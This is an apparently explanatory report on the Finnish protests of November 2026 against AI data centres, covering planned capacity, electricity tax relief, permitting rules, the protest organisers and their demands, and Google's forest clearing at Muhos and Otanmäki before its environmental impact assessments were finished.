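# The Finnish protests against AI data centres of 7 November 2026

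## Why are so many data centres planned in Finland?

On 7 November 2026 about 1,300 people marched in Helsinki against the building of data centres, and people in several smaller Finnish towns protested the same day. The building boom they oppose is very large for a country of 5.6 million people. The Confederation of Finnish Industries (EK), the main employers' federation, values the data centres planned or under construction at about 80 billion euros, according to *欧洲多国爆发抗议，要求暂停数据中心建设* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the protests. Google alone plans to spend at least 13 billion euros in 2027 and 2028 (Google, 2026).

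### What a data centre does

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data or run software. Anyone who opens a web page, pays by card or asks a chatbot a question is using a computer in one. The building supplies the computers with electricity, fast network links, backup power for when the grid fails, and cooling. They need a lot of cooling because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat.

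AI has raised demand for computing in two ways. Training a model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and once people use the model, every answer takes more computing. *Case* (Jortikka, Saarinen and Jennel, 2026), an analysis of the Finnish construction business for the research firm Inderes, names the AI boom as the main driver of data-centre building. The largest technology companies, known as hyperscalers, have multiplied their spending within a few years because they are short of computing capacity. They build for their own needs. Other developers rent their sites out and typically decide to build only once a customer has reserved the capacity.

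A data centre's size is usually measured by the power it draws at a given moment, in megawatts (MW). The energy it uses over time is measured in megawatt-hours (MWh) or terawatt-hours (TWh), and one TWh is a million MWh. Jukka Manner (2026), in *The data centre boom in Finland and its grid implications*, a set of slides for a research workshop, calculates the yearly energy use of the largest project planned in Finland as of June 2026. Drawing a constant 560 MW, it would use about 4.9 TWh a year (560 MW × 24 hours × 365 days). That is as much as 1.6 million electric cars, each using about 3 MWh to drive 15,000 kilometres a year. A constant 1,000 MW is 8.76 TWh a year. These figures are upper limits, because data centres rarely run at full rated power all year.

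### What draws developers to Finland

Finland's cold climate reduces the need for cooling, as the trade site Converge Digest notes, and so saves data centre operators money. Operators also increasingly design their sites to feed waste heat into municipal district heating, the networks of hot-water pipes that warm many Finnish homes. Nordic Labour Journal's *Finland attracts data centres with cheap electricity and a cool climate* quotes the Finnish banker Björn Wahlroos, who once told a television interviewer that Finland has "a climate that is only good for one thing: cooling data centres". He was complaining about how little else the country offers investors.

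Electricity probably matters more, because a data centre buys it around the clock. Finland's comes mostly from nuclear, hydro and wind power, which suits companies that have promised to cut their emissions. It is also cheap on average. In Manner's figures for January 2025 to mid-2026, the price averaged 6.23 cents per kilowatt-hour and ranged from minus 2.14 to 82.19 cents. An owner who cannot switch the computers off in expensive hours pays close to the average, so the spikes are less of a deterrent than they look.

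Closed paper mills also provide suitable land for data centres in Finland. A mill site usually has industrial zoning, roads, water and a grid connection strong enough for papermaking, which uses a lot of power. Google converted a former mill at Hamina, on the south coast, 15 years ago (Koley, 2026, *Google deepens its commitment to Finland with a €13 billion investment*). In Kajaani, a town in the north-east, the Icelandic company Borealis is expanding a data centre in a riverside district that once housed wood and paper plants. The French company Sesterce plans a 200 MW AI data centre in the Kaipola mill at Jämsä, which closed in 2021, according to Daily Baltic's *French firm plans 10 billion euro AI data centre in Finland* (2026). Google's new sites at Muhos and Otanmäki, however, are on land that was forest.

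### The roadmap and the tax relief

Data centres in Finland also had a tax advantage until the summer of 2026. Finland taxes electricity in two classes, and from 2014 data centres with a total power above 5 MW qualified for the lower rate. *Talousarvioaloite määrärahan lisäämisestä sähköveron tuottoon datakeskusten verotuen poistosta johtuen*, a budget motion by the MP Johannes Yrttiaho (2025), counted the difference between the two rates, 0.05 and 2.24 cents per kilowatt-hour, as state aid.

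The government proposed a bill to Eduskunta, the Finnish Parliament, to move data centres to the general electricity tax rate on 1 July 2026, and the lower rate ended that summer. The government expected the change to raise an extra 47 million euros a year. It costs a site that draws a constant 100 MW about 19 million euros a year, and adds roughly a third to the average electricity price in Manner's data. The old relief had no ceiling, so its cost to the state would have grown with the industry, reaching about 380 million euros a year at 2,000 MW of constant use.

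The government was preparing a new tax relief while ending another. MTV Uutiset reported that Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's National Coalition Party feared the higher tax would lead Google to abandon its investments in Kajaani and Muhos. Both sides could also cite Finland's neighbours. In the debate recorded in Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 103/2025 rd* (2025), a speaker pointed out that neighbouring countries had abolished similar reliefs, and the MP Timo Harakka called out that Sweden had brought its own back.

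The government meant to base the new support on its national roadmap for data centres. Veli-Matti Mattila, a former chief executive of the telecoms company Elisa, led that work and handed the report to Orpo. Parliament's Finance Committee, in Eduskunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö VaVM 28/2025 vp* (2025), says the project studied Finland's strengths in competing internationally for data centres, and the centres' effects on the economy, the electricity system, the environment and security. The summary in the OECD's *National Roadmap for Data Centres* (2026) adds that the report proposes national aims for "high-value" centres and ties their location to grid capacity and fossil-free power. Mattila wanted lower electricity taxes and lighter permit rules. He also wanted operators to register what they do, a concession to people who worry about who is computing what in Finland. Orpo welcomed the report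 as good for the economy, especially outside the main growth areas, though the government said its interest was in jobs, tax income and innovation rather than the data centres themselves.

On 1 September 2026, after the coalition's talks on the 2027 budget, Finance Minister Riikka Purra announced that the government had dropped the new relief before it took effect. Kaleva's *Hallitus sai budjettiriihen päätökseen päivässä* (2026) describes it as a fixed-term relief of 30 million euros a year. According to Xinhua's *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers* (2026), Purra's reason was that Finland's appeal to investors did not depend on tax subsidies. Orpo agreed that the country remained very attractive, and added that it also needed enough electricity.

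Kaleva reported that even the industry's own lobby group had considered the relief pointless in the form the government planned. This may be because 30 million euros would have cancelled the tax rise on only about 156 MW of constant use, little more than a quarter of what the largest single project would draw. Google announced its 13 billion euro investment eight days after Purra's announcement, so Purra seems to have been right about Google at least. But Google was already far along with its plans, so its decision is weak evidence of what would attract the next company.

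### Who decides

No single authority approves data centres in Finland, so under the present rules a developer needs separate decisions from the municipality, the state and the grid company. Uusitalo (2026) reported in July, in *Hallitus ajaa datakeskushankkeita valvottaviksi*, that setting up a data centre required no specific permit, but that the government had drafted a law that would require one for foreign investors' projects.

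The municipality draws up the zoning plan, which determines what can be built where, and grants the building permit. It often also owns the land and sells or leases it to the developer. Laihela, a small municipality near Vaasa on the west coast, shows how early in a project this can happen. In autumn 2026 its technical board approved leasing two industrial plots, with room for 13,000 square metres of building, to the company SR-Kiinteistöt, and the matter went on to the municipal executive. According to Evertiq's *Finland blir nytt nav för datacenter* (2026), nobody yet knew who would run the centre, and the local grid had no capacity for it. The municipal manager, Jari Rantala, wanted it anyway. Laihela's finances are weak, and a data centre would bring in property tax and a few jobs.

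The state's Licensing and Supervision Agency (Lupa- ja valvontavirasto) supervises environmental permits and environmental impact assessments. An environmental impact assessment (EIA; YVA in Finnish) is the study and public consultation that Finnish law requires for projects likely to have significant environmental effects. The developer first publishes a programme of what it will examine and later a report of what it found, and residents can comment on both. The agency then gives its reasoned conclusion about the effects.

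An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is not a permit, and a bad result does not in itself stop a project. The law requires the assessment early, while alternatives are still open, and authorities cannot grant the permits that depend on it until it is complete. A developer who clears the ground first has already caused some of the effects that the EIA was supposed to examine. This is the complaint about one of Google's projects, where 凤凰网 reports that builders removed forest and topsoil and made roads before the assessment was finished.

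The grid company makes the last decision. Large sites need a connection agreement with Fingrid, which runs the national transmission grid, while smaller sites deal with a local network company. Jortikka and colleagues write that Fingrid will not process a connection agreement until the developer holds a legally binding building permit. This rule partly explains why Finland has so many planned data centres.

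### How many are only plans

Fingrid's rule leads developers to apply for building permits long before they have decided to build. The effect shows in the national statistics, where data centres are classed as "transport buildings". That category made up about 5% of the building volume granted permits from 2015 to 2023, and now makes up around a quarter. Its share of the volume that builders started has risen much less, to an average of about 7% over the twelve months to June 2026.

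Jortikka and colleagues expect developers to postpone or abandon a significant part of the projects they have permits for. There are more projects with permits than likely customers, and the developers are largely competing for the same customers. Some developers also pursue sites in several countries at once but intend to build on only one. A municipality that has zoned land and granted a permit may therefore be one of several candidates without knowing it.

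EK's register gives the best count by stage. On 30 June 2026 it held 14 projects under construction, 28 more with an investment decision, and 86 in planning or preliminary study. About two-thirds of the projects, in other words, had no decision behind them. Manner counted megawatts at about the same time and arrived at nearly the same proportion:

| Stage, June 2026 | Capacity |
| --- | --- |
| Investment decision made, or start date known (by the end of 2027) | 2,446 MW |
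| In planning (by the end of 2029) | 3,310 MW |
| Feasibility study | 2,020 MW |
| All projects | 7,777 MW |

By the autumn, at least 23 large centres were under construction, according to *Datakeskukset tuovat talotekniikkaan kaivattua kasvua* (Laine, 2026), an article for the trade association of heating and plumbing contractors. Evertiq reports that about as many were far along in planning. The increase from 14 to 23 in a few months may be partly due to different ways of counting, as well as to new construction.

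Estimates of Finland's current data centre capacity vary widely. Manner puts it at 285 MW, half of it Google's. Laine, citing the industry's Finnish Data Center Association, gives 368 MW in 50 centres. Helsinki Times' *Data centres set to consume nearly a fifth of Finland's electricity by 2030* (2026) reports about 450 MW, from a study by VTT, the state-owned research centre, for the same association. The estimates probably differ partly because some count the power the centres could draw and others the power they do draw. As a rough check, the government's tax estimate of 47 million euros, at 2.19 cents per kilowatt-hour, implies consumption of about 2.1 TWh a year, or an average of some 245 MW. That is close to Manner's figure, and the larger ones look more like installed capacity.

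Whichever figure is right, the plans are many times larger than existing capacity, and the industry does not expect to build them all soon. VTT estimates that capacity will reach between 1,953 and 3,368 MW by 2030. Antti Poikola, the association's director, said in October that it could reach 2,800 MW. Even reaching VTT's upper figure would mean adding about 2,900 MW, less than two-fifths of the total in Manner's list.

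The same caution applies to investment estimates. VTT expects 16.5 to 32 billion euros of construction investment by 2030, far below EK's 80 billion, partly because EK's total includes projects that may never start. EK's total may also include computers that VTT's leaves out. VTT's range equals about 11 million euros per added megawatt, close to the usual European cost of the building alone, whereas Sesterce's budget for Jämsä is 50 million euros per megawatt and presumably includes the chips. Growth at the upper end of VTT's range would still change the country's power system, since data centres would then use as much as 19% of Finland's electricity.

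## What happened on 7 November 2026, who organised it and what did they demand?

The campaign behind the November marches began in September 2026 with a citizens' initiative, a proposal that Parliament must take up if 50,000 voters sign it within six months. Google had just announced its 13 billion euro investment, and people started to worry immediately, says Sakari Bister, one of the campaign's organisers, in *Finland's Data Centre Protests* (2026), an interview with The Break—Down, a magazine on capitalism and the climate. Companies were announcing new data centres every couple of weeks, and municipalities were approving them without considering their total electricity use.

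Bister says more than 140 plans were public by September. EK's register listed 128 projects at the end of June. If the two counts are comparable, the number grew by about one project a week over the summer. A resident reading the news could not easily tell which of these plans had an investment decision behind them.

Bister's group, Rein in the Data Centres (Datakeskukset kuriin), wants stricter rules for the industry and launched the initiative to get people talking about them. Two days later, news broke that Google had felled hundreds of hectares of forest for a data centre at Muhos, near the northern city of Oulu. The campaign had already begun, but anger over the felling probably explains much of its growth.

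The six-month period for collecting signatures ends in March 2027. A successful initiative only obliges Parliament to consider the proposal, which it can reject. If the signatures come in close to the deadline, the decision will fall to the Parliament that Finns elect in April 2027. Bister judges the initiative mainly by the debate it started and the dozens of local petitions and initiatives that now exist around the country.

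A much smaller protest preceded the November marches in Helsinki. On Monday 12 October, around 100 people stood outside Google's Finnish headquarters on Arkadiankatu, in the city centre, between 4 and 5 pm. According to Helsinki Times' *Protesters gathered outside Google's Helsinki office over data centre projects* (2026), they were protesting against the forest clearances at Muhos and Kajaani, the municipality that includes Otanmäki. They wanted stronger environmental laws and wanted companies to be held accountable for the damage they do. Luontoliitto, a Finnish nature organisation for children and young people, organised the protest and later helped organise the November march, which targeted the whole industry rather than just Google.

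### The march in Helsinki

The procession left Railway Square, beside the central station, at 1 p.m. on Saturday. It went past Google's office on Arkadiankatu and ended with a gathering at Parliament House. Laakkonen (2026) reports in *Yli tuhat ihmistä osoitti mieltä datakeskuksia vastaan Helsingissä* that the police told the Finnish news agency STT the march was peaceful.

Some placards called for an end to the destruction of forests. Kaleva's *Yli tuhat ihmistä osoitti mieltä datakeskuksia vastaan Helsingissä* (2026) reports that others called Finland the land of thousands of "datakusetus". The slogan plays on the country's nickname, the land of a thousand lakes, and blends *datakeskus* (data centre) with *kusetus*, a coarse word for a con.

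Sommer Ackerman, who coordinates Luontoliitto's youth policy group, told STT, "Nobody has asked us anything." Ackerman said people read about data centres in the news every day and were frustrated and angry.

The law does let residents comment on environmental impact assessments, but their comments are of little use if the developer clears the site first. Bister says municipalities do not always put the plans through the usual public comment, because many are short of money and may see a data centre as their last hope.

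Elokapina, the Finnish branch of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion, put more emphasis on the burden on ordinary people. Kaleva's *Datakeskuksien vastustajat osoittavat mieltä Oulussa ja useissa muissa kaupungeissa* (2026) quotes the organisers' press release, in which the Elokapina activist Saaga Veikkolainen said that Finland welcomes the technology giants with open arms, that they cut down its forests illegally in return, and that ordinary people are left with higher electricity bills and damaged nature. Police are still investigating the felling at Muhos, and no court has ruled it illegal.

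### Turnout and the other cities

The organisers counted about 1,500 people in Helsinki, while the police estimated that about 1,300 were present at the peak. Both may be right, because the organisers may have counted everyone who joined along the way. The public broadcaster Yle also reported about 1,300, and Bloomberg repeated that figure in a report that Deccan Chronicle published as *AI Backlash Spreads Across Europe With Data Center Protests* (2026). Yle probably got its figure from the police, in which case it does not independently confirm their estimate.

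| Place | Turnout on 7 November | Who gave the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helsinki | about 1,500 | Organisers |
| Helsinki | at most about 1,300 at one time | Police |
| Tampere | about 500 | Ackerman, for the organisers |
| Oulu | about 150 | Ackerman, for the organisers |
| Oulu | more than 100 | Kaleva's reporter |
| All of Finland | about 3,000 | Organisers |

The national figure comes from *Yli tuhat ihmistä marssi datakeskuksia vastaan* (2026), a report in Tiedonantaja, the newspaper of the Communist Party of Finland. The organisers' figures for Helsinki, Tampere and Oulu add up to 2,150. The remaining 850 or so people would have been in Turku, Jyväskylä and anywhere else that held a protest, which is plausible if one of those protests was about as large as Tampere's. Using the police figure for Helsinki instead would bring the total to about 2,800.

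The four places that STT named besides Helsinki are among the seven largest municipalities in Finland, although Bloomberg wrote of protests in "several smaller towns". STT's list was incomplete, so people may also have protested closer to the building sites, but most of the known turnout was in cities some distance from any of Google's new projects.

Oulu is the exception, since it neighbours Muhos. The Oulu protesters met in Franzén Park. STT's advance notice also mentioned the Licensing and Supervision Agency, probably because the organisers wanted to meet near its office. The agency would be an obvious target, because it supervises the assessment that Google had not finished when it cleared the forest.

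A long line of people walked from the park through the city centre. *Stop datakeskuksille!* (Kontro, 2026) describes Iiris Huotari leading the chants with a megaphone, including one that the forests "belong to us, not to companies". Huotari was milder when speaking to the newspaper, saying it was important to have a broad discussion of how data centres could affect nature and people.

### The organisers

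Seven groups organised the Helsinki march, according to Laakkonen, and only Rein in the Data Centres exists because of data centres. The others already had members and experience of protest:

- Luontoliitto's youth policy group, which Ackerman coordinates.
- Elokapina, known in Finland for blocking roads in Helsinki.
- Metsäliike ("Forest Movement"), which campaigns against logging in valuable natural forests.
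- Maan ystävät, the Finnish branch of Friends of the Earth.
- Aseistakieltäytyjäliitto, a peace organisation that supports conscientious objectors.
- Emilia, a left-wing group.

This helps explain how a protest of 100 people grew into a march of 1,300 in less than four weeks. It also explains why forests were so prominent, since four of the seven groups work on nature or the climate.

The list makes the campaign look like a project of the environmental left, and Bister's politics are consistent with that. In the interview he attacks the government's spending cuts and says it exaggerates the value of any investment. He also expects the AI boom to prove a bubble and says the data centres now being built have almost no real value.

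But Bister also says that the initiative brought together people who had never shared a cause, from young art students in the city to older couples in rural eastern Finland. As an organiser, Bister has reason to describe the movement as broad. The local petitions are better evidence of that breadth than the march, because people who live near a planned site can sign one without agreeing with Elokapina about anything else.

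### The demands

In their press release the organisers said that companies were announcing projects faster than the state and the municipalities could develop rules for them. As a result, nobody was responsible for the whole or for assessing its effects. Tiedonantaja gives the fullest list of what the protesters wanted:

- a freeze on data centre projects until the regulation of the industry is in order
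- national coordination of permits for data centres
- a limit on the total number of data centres
- heavy sanctions for companies that destroy the environment
- a secure supply of electricity
- no rise in electricity prices because of data centres

The freeze is the main demand and the one that all the reports mention. It would halt new projects until the rules were good enough, but the protesters did not tie this condition to a particular law or date, so they and a future government could easily disagree about when it was met. The government's draft law on foreign investors' projects, for example, would introduce a permit for some data centres but would not limit how many Finland builds.

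It is also unclear which projects the freeze would cover. A freeze on projects still in planning would mostly delay plans that may never go ahead. Stopping work on sites under construction would be far more drastic, and the state might have to compensate the owners. Google's sites are a hard case because they prompted many people to protest and work there had already begun.

The case for national coordination is stronger. Each municipality decides about its own land and collects the property tax, while the whole country shares the power system. A municipality such as Laihela therefore has good reason to approve a data centre even if the national total is too large. National coordination would also reveal when a developer was pursuing several sites but meant to build on only one. The organisers slightly overstate the problem when they say that nobody has the whole picture, because Fingrid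 must plan for the total load on its grid. But Fingrid considers only electricity and is the last to decide.

Veli-Matti Mattila's roadmap for the government also proposed national aims. But Mattila saw coordination as a way to attract the best projects, while the protesters want to use it to keep projects out.

The limit on the total has no figure, and the Finnish word in Tiedonantaja's report, *kokonaismäärä*, can mean either the number of data centres or their total amount. By Laine's figures, the existing centres average about 7 MW each, while the largest planned project would draw 560 MW. A limit on the number would count each of these as one centre and might encourage developers to build fewer, larger sites. A limit in megawatts would better address the protesters' concerns about electricity, but it would do little for forests, because the area a developer clears depends on the site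 as well as on the power.

The demand for sanctions carries over from the October protest and is clearly about Muhos. A company in a hurry has a reason to break the rules if doing so costs less than waiting for an assessment. Bister claims that emails and messages show Google knew the law and felled the trees anyway.

The demand about prices is the harder of the two electricity demands to turn into law. Parliament can make a data centre pay for its grid connection or switch off during shortages, but it does not set the market price. Bister overstates the problem when he says that data centres could, by some estimates, triple Finland's energy consumption. If developers built all 7,777 MW on Manner's June list and ran it at full power all year, the centres would use about 68 TWh. Finland already uses at least 80 TWh of electricity a year, so its electricity consumption would less than double.

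### The European days of action

The Finnish protests were part of a campaign by Stop Dirty Data Centres, a coalition of climate and local democracy groups. Its call to action, *Basta de centros de datos*, invited people across Europe to protest on 6 and 7 November against polluting and hyperscale data centres. More than 100 organisations backed a moratorium on large data centres, according to Euronews' *Protests across Europe to call for freeze on new large data centres* (2026).

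The European demand is narrower than the Finnish one. It concerns new, large data centres, and the coalition's representatives told Bloomberg that they wanted to stop the "unchecked expansion" of AI data centres in particular. The Finnish organisers did not exempt small centres or those unrelated to AI. A freeze on every data centre would also stop a hospital or a bank from building a small one, which the European wording would allow. The difference may not matter much in Finland, since nearly all the projects that people are angry about are large.

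More broadly, the coalition wants to prevent the technology industry from taking democracy "hostage". The Finnish protesters made a similar but more concrete complaint, that the municipalities and the government had let Google in without asking them.

Dublin had the larger of the two marches that Bloomberg counted, with about 2,000 people according to the Irish broadcaster RTE. Ireland has about as many people as Finland, and its data centres already use more than a fifth of its electricity, slightly above the highest share forecast for Finland in 2030. Finland had a protest of similar size at a much earlier stage of data centre construction, which suggests that the felling of trees mattered more than the amount of computing. A Hungarian report on both protests, *Írországban és Finnországban is tüntettek az adatközpontok elszaporodása ellen* (Czinkóczi, 2026), lists water pollution and noise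 as the protesters' worries.

People in Denmark protested at a Microsoft data centre near Køge, south of Copenhagen, and the campaign listed further protests in Britain, Poland and Germany. Ålandstidningen's *Protester mot datacenter runtom i Europa* (2026) describes the participants as a broad collection of activist groups and other organisations.

The coalition probably gave the Finnish organisers a date and a slogan more than a cause. Its website carries the slogan in 14 languages, including Breton, Welsh and Scots, but not in Finnish, though this is only weak evidence because Danish is missing too. Some of the arguments came from abroad. Bister says that Finns had been following American reports of extreme water use and noise, and Euronews described the European protests as a sign that a backlash had reached Europe after playing a part in that week's American midterm elections.

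### The Independence Day rally

The next large protest in Helsinki was on Sunday 6 December, Finland's Independence Day, and the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg took part. She had arrived in Turku by ferry on the Friday before, according to The New Finland's *Greta Thunberg arrives in Finland for Independence Day data centre protest* (2026). Five days before the rally, Finland had dropped a criminal case against her over a June 2024 protest in Helsinki, because the authorities had not served her a summons in time.

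According to the Russian news site Life.ru, which cites Yle, several hundred people walked from the University of Helsinki to Market Square, next to the presidential palace. The president traditionally holds a televised reception at the palace that evening, so the protesters had chosen the day and place in Finland most likely to get them attention. Thunberg told them that people all over the world supported their demands and that there was still time to change things. She finished by shouting a slogan in Finnish against data centres. There were no clashes or mass arrests.

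The rally was clearly smaller than the November march, despite its famous speaker. The movement was not necessarily shrinking, because many Finns spend Independence Day at home with their families and no Europe-wide campaign was behind this date. Life.ru lists complaints about electricity and water use, constant noise, and the small number of jobs once building ends, but does not mention forests. This may only reflect how a foreign site summarised the protest. The complaints it lists apply to data centres anywhere in Finland, and Google could not address them by replanting trees at Muhos.

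## What did Google do at Muhos and Otanmäki, and was it legal?

In 2026 Google's subsidiary Tuike Finland cleared 330 hectares of forest at Muhos and just under 200 hectares at Otanmäki for data centres, before finishing the environmental impact assessment (EIA) for either site. The Muhos felling was probably illegal, because Finnish law requires an assessment before clearing 200 hectares or more. The Otanmäki felling was just below that threshold, so its legality is less clear. No court has ruled on either case.

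### The plan and the two sites

Google announced its 13 billion euro plan on 9 September 2026 and calls it the company's largest single investment in Europe. The plan would expand the existing centre at Hamina and add two further north, at Leppiniemi in Muhos and at Otanmäki in Kajaani, about 100 kilometres south-east of Leppiniemi. Demokraatti's *Luonnonsuojeluliitto* (2026), an STT report in a Finnish political magazine, says that Google is also planning a centre at Vaala, and that experts do not expect all of the money to stay in Finland. Under the deal, Google will also buy half the output of the Loviisa nuclear power plant for two decades, according to The Break—Down.

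Tuike had been preparing both new sites since at least 2025, when the Natural Resources Institute (Luonnonvarakeskus), a state research body, commented on its plans. The institute's *Lausuntopyyntö Tuike Finland Oy:n Muhoksen palvelinkeskushankkeen YVA-ohjelmasta* (2025) gives the size of the Muhos project, and its *Kajaani-Otanmäki Palvelinkeskus -hankkeen YVA-arviointiohjelma* (2025) gives the size of the Otanmäki project.

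| | Muhos | Otanmäki |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project area in the 2025 plans | about 571 ha | 405 ha |
| Data centre buildings in the 2025 plans | 9 | 8 |
| Forest cleared | 330 ha | just under 200 ha |
| Cleared share of the project area | about 58% | nearly half |
| Trees felled (campaigners' estimate) | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Trees per hectare | about 750 | about 750 |

The shares are correct only if all the felling was inside the project areas. By September 2026 the Muhos project consisted of only two data centre buildings, according to Demokraatti's *Muhoksen Google-työmaahakkuilta puuttui vaikutusarviointi* (2026). These may be the first phase of the nine. If so, Tuike cleared more than half of the area for two of the nine buildings.

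### How many trees, and what kind of forest?

Google confirmed the areas to Yle, but the tree counts are activists' estimates, as InternetUA's *У Фінляндії розслідують вирубку лісу для датацентру Google* (2026) notes in a summary of The Guardian's reporting. The counts come to about 750 trees per hectare at both sites, so the activists probably multiplied the area by a typical density. They are plausible but add little to the figures in hectares.

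Some accounts misstate the number of trees felled. In an interview, Sakari Bister, the organiser from Rein in the Data Centres, says more than 400,000 were felled at Muhos, but that is the campaigners' total for Muhos and Otanmäki together. His version would mean about 1,200 trees per hectare at Muhos and none felled at Otanmäki. The interview's introduction correctly gives 400,000 as the total for both sites.

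*Finland Orders Google to Suspend New Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026), published on the American site Futurism, contains a different mistake. It gives the right area, more than 1,300 acres (about 530 hectares), but its headline refers to contractors paving over "protected forests". The Licensing and Supervision Agency accuses Tuike of removing trees, stripping topsoil, building site roads and storage areas, and altering ditches and culverts, but not of building on protected land.

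It is harder to establish which habitats disappeared. Google's communications manager, Michiel Sallaets, told STT in September that the company had surveyed nature across the whole area so it could protect the valuable parts during the forestry work. If that is right, most of what Tuike felled was ordinary forest. But this is the company's own account, and an EIA is partly meant to check such accounts. Sallaets also described the work as selective harvesting, which is hard to reconcile with clearing 330 hectares.

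The loss is also more complete than after ordinary logging. Clear-cutting leaves the soil and much of the ground vegetation in place, and a Finnish forest owner has to make sure that new trees grow there. Tuike removed the topsoil and planned to build on the land. It dug ditches, which suggests that part of the ground was wet, and the agency has linked the ditches to signs of acidification in nearby water.

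### The order of events

The felling at Muhos had ended by the time Google announced its investment in September, although The Break—Down's introduction suggests that Google began the groundwork after the announcement. STT and the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat reconstructed what happened in the spring from letters between Tuike and the authorities.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September 2025 | The regional authority publishes Tuike's EIA programme for Muhos |
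| January 2026 | The Finnish Forest Centre receives notice of the felling at Otanmäki |
| March | Felling begins at Muhos |
| 30 April | Tuike asks the agency whether the Muhos felling needs an EIA |
| May | The agency answers that it does |
| June | Muhos's building authority says that work can begin, according to Tuike |
| August | Heavy rain causes runoff problems at Muhos; the felling ends |
| 9 September | Google announces the 13 billion euro investment |
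| 17 September | STT publishes the allegation of illegal felling |
| 18 September | The agency asks Tuike, Muhos and Kajaani for explanations |
| 6 October | The agency calls on Tuike to stop work at both sites, and Google agrees |
| 13 October | Google's country manager apologises |
| about 22 October | The agency announces that it has asked the police to investigate |
| 29 October | The police announce a pre-trial investigation |
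| 24 November | The agency allows necessary water management at Muhos |

Google already owned the land at both sites, so it could start without waiting for a sale or a lease.

The allegation came from Hanna Halmeenpää, board chair of the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation (Suomen luonnonsuojeluliitto). Halmeenpää said that Tuike had shown either gross incompetence or gross disregard for Finnish law, and at worst both. The association asked the agency to open a case and to stop construction at Muhos until the EIA was complete.

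The same day, Sallaets denied that Google had broken the law. But the agency had already begun looking into the matter, and it confirmed to STT that the forestry work had started before the assessments were finished. That has not been disputed since, but there is still disagreement over whether the law allowed the work to start that early.

### The 200-hectare rule

Finnish law requires an EIA before anyone permanently removes the trees from a continuous area of more than 200 hectares. Ordinary logging doesn't count, because the forest grows back. Clearing land for a data centre is permanent, and the Muhos felling covered 330 hectares, 65% over the threshold.

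In a letter dated 30 April, before the public knew about the felling, Tuike asked the agency for a screening decision, a ruling on whether an individual project needs an EIA. It wanted the authorities to be able to decide on permits without waiting for the full procedure. *HS* (Peltonen, 2026), a summary of Helsingin Sanomat's findings for the northern newspaper Kaleva, describes the request as an attempt to get an exemption from the rule.

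The consultancy Ramboll, which wrote the grounds for the request, argued that the early stage of the project needed no EIA because Tuike would not be recovering the timber for sale. Ramboll presumably read the rule as one about forestry, which would not cover a company that only wanted the land. This argument is weak because the rule concerns the permanent loss of forest, and the effects on wildlife and water are the same whether or not anyone sells the logs.

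The argument also had a factual problem, because someone did sell timber from the site. In a September statement, Sallaets promised any proceeds to local projects, which implies a sale. Giving the money away would not change the fact that the timber was sold.

The agency rejected the request in May, saying that no separate decision was needed and that Tuike had to go through the normal assessment, partly because of the size of the felling area. Satellite data show that the felling continued until August.

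The 200-hectare rule may not apply at Otanmäki. Tuike says it cleared less than 200 hectares there, though the agency had not yet checked this in September. The whole project area is 405 hectares, so the total will pass the limit if Tuike later clears much more of it for the eight planned buildings. Authorities have good reason to count all the felling together, because a developer could otherwise avoid the rule by clearing in stages. But Tuike can fairly answer that it has not yet felled the rest.

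### Clearing the ground during an assessment

The agency's case against Tuike does not depend only on the 200-hectare rule, because both data centres were already going through EIA. Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus' *YVA-kuulutus* (2025), a notice from the regional authority that then handled such cases, announced Tuike's EIA programme for Muhos on 29 September 2025, about six months before the felling began. The authority for the Kajaani region had given its statement on the Otanmäki programme ten days earlier. Google therefore knew that it had to assess both projects, but how much it could do in the meantime was still unsettled.

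The agency says Google could do very little before an assessment, which has to come before essential preparatory work as well as before the permits. Tommi Muilu, who heads the agency's environmental department, said that large-scale clearing can leave fewer alternatives to compare and fewer chances to prevent harm.

At Otanmäki, for example, Tuike's programme set out two options: constructing all eight buildings at once, or in stages. Building in stages could have left part of the forest standing for years, and perhaps for good if demand for computing fell. By clearing nearly half of the project area at the start, Tuike gave up much of that advantage before anyone had compared the two options.

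The clearing also makes the assessment harder. It has to compare the data centre with the site as it was before, and much of the original site at Muhos is gone. Tuike's earlier nature surveys are now the main record of what lived there, and nobody can go back to check for anything they may have missed.

### Google's defence

According to Demokraatti's *Esitutkinta ympäristön turmelemisesta Googlen datakeskustyömaalla* (2026), Google believed that forest-use notices under the Forest Act allowed it to fell the trees, and that section 109 of the Building Act allowed it to do the preparatory work.

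A forest-use notice, which a landowner sends to the Finnish Forest Centre, a state body, before felling, is not a permit application. This is the best part of Google's defence, because the EIA law works mainly by making authorities withhold permits. If felling needs only a notice, there is no permit to withhold, and a landowner could reasonably think that the felling can go ahead.

The defence under the Building Act is similar. Tuike says that the building authority in Muhos confirmed in June 2026 that it had received the company's notice and that work could begin. If so, this helps the company's claim of good faith. But the felling had begun three months earlier, so Tuike cannot have relied on the June confirmation when it started. A municipal building authority also has no power to release a developer from an EIA, and by June the agency that supervises EIAs had already told Tuike that it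 needed one.

Following one law does not excuse a company from another. Google may well have filed every notice that the Forest Act requires, and Sallaets could be right that the felling fully complied with that act, but the felling could still have broken the EIA law.

### The missing landscape permit

Tuike may also have needed a landscape work permit, which the municipality grants for felling and earthworks that change the landscape. Demokraatti's *Viranomaiset kiinnostuivat Googlen keskustyömaiden hakkuista* (2026) sets out the agency's reasoning. Muhos and Kajaani had both approved detailed zoning plans for the sites, and opponents had appealed to the administrative court. While such an appeal is pending, a building ban applies to the area, and felling and earthworks there require the permit from the day the municipality approved the plan.

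The municipality of Muhos seems to have thought at first that a permit was necessary. In April it asked the agency for a statement on a permit application, and the agency gave one in May. The agency heard nothing about a decision. In September the agency asked Muhos whether it had left the application undecided on its own initiative and, if so, why its building authority had earlier considered the permit necessary.

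In June the building authority told Tuike that work could begin, and it seems Muhos may have accepted a notice in place of a permit. A permit is a formal decision, so it would have had to wait for the EIA, and opponents could have appealed it. Sari Myllyoja, the head of unit handling the case at the agency, pointed out that municipalities have their own duty to check that such projects are lawful. Muhos also had money at stake, since it had signed a land-use agreement with Tuike worth 26 million euros.

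This may be the more important issue for Otanmäki, because the permit requirement has no 200-hectare threshold. If the ban was in force when Tuike felled the trees there, Tuike needed a permit even for an area under 200 hectares. The ban would not cover felling done before Kajaani approved its plan, although the older master plan could still have required a permit.

### Was the halt an order?

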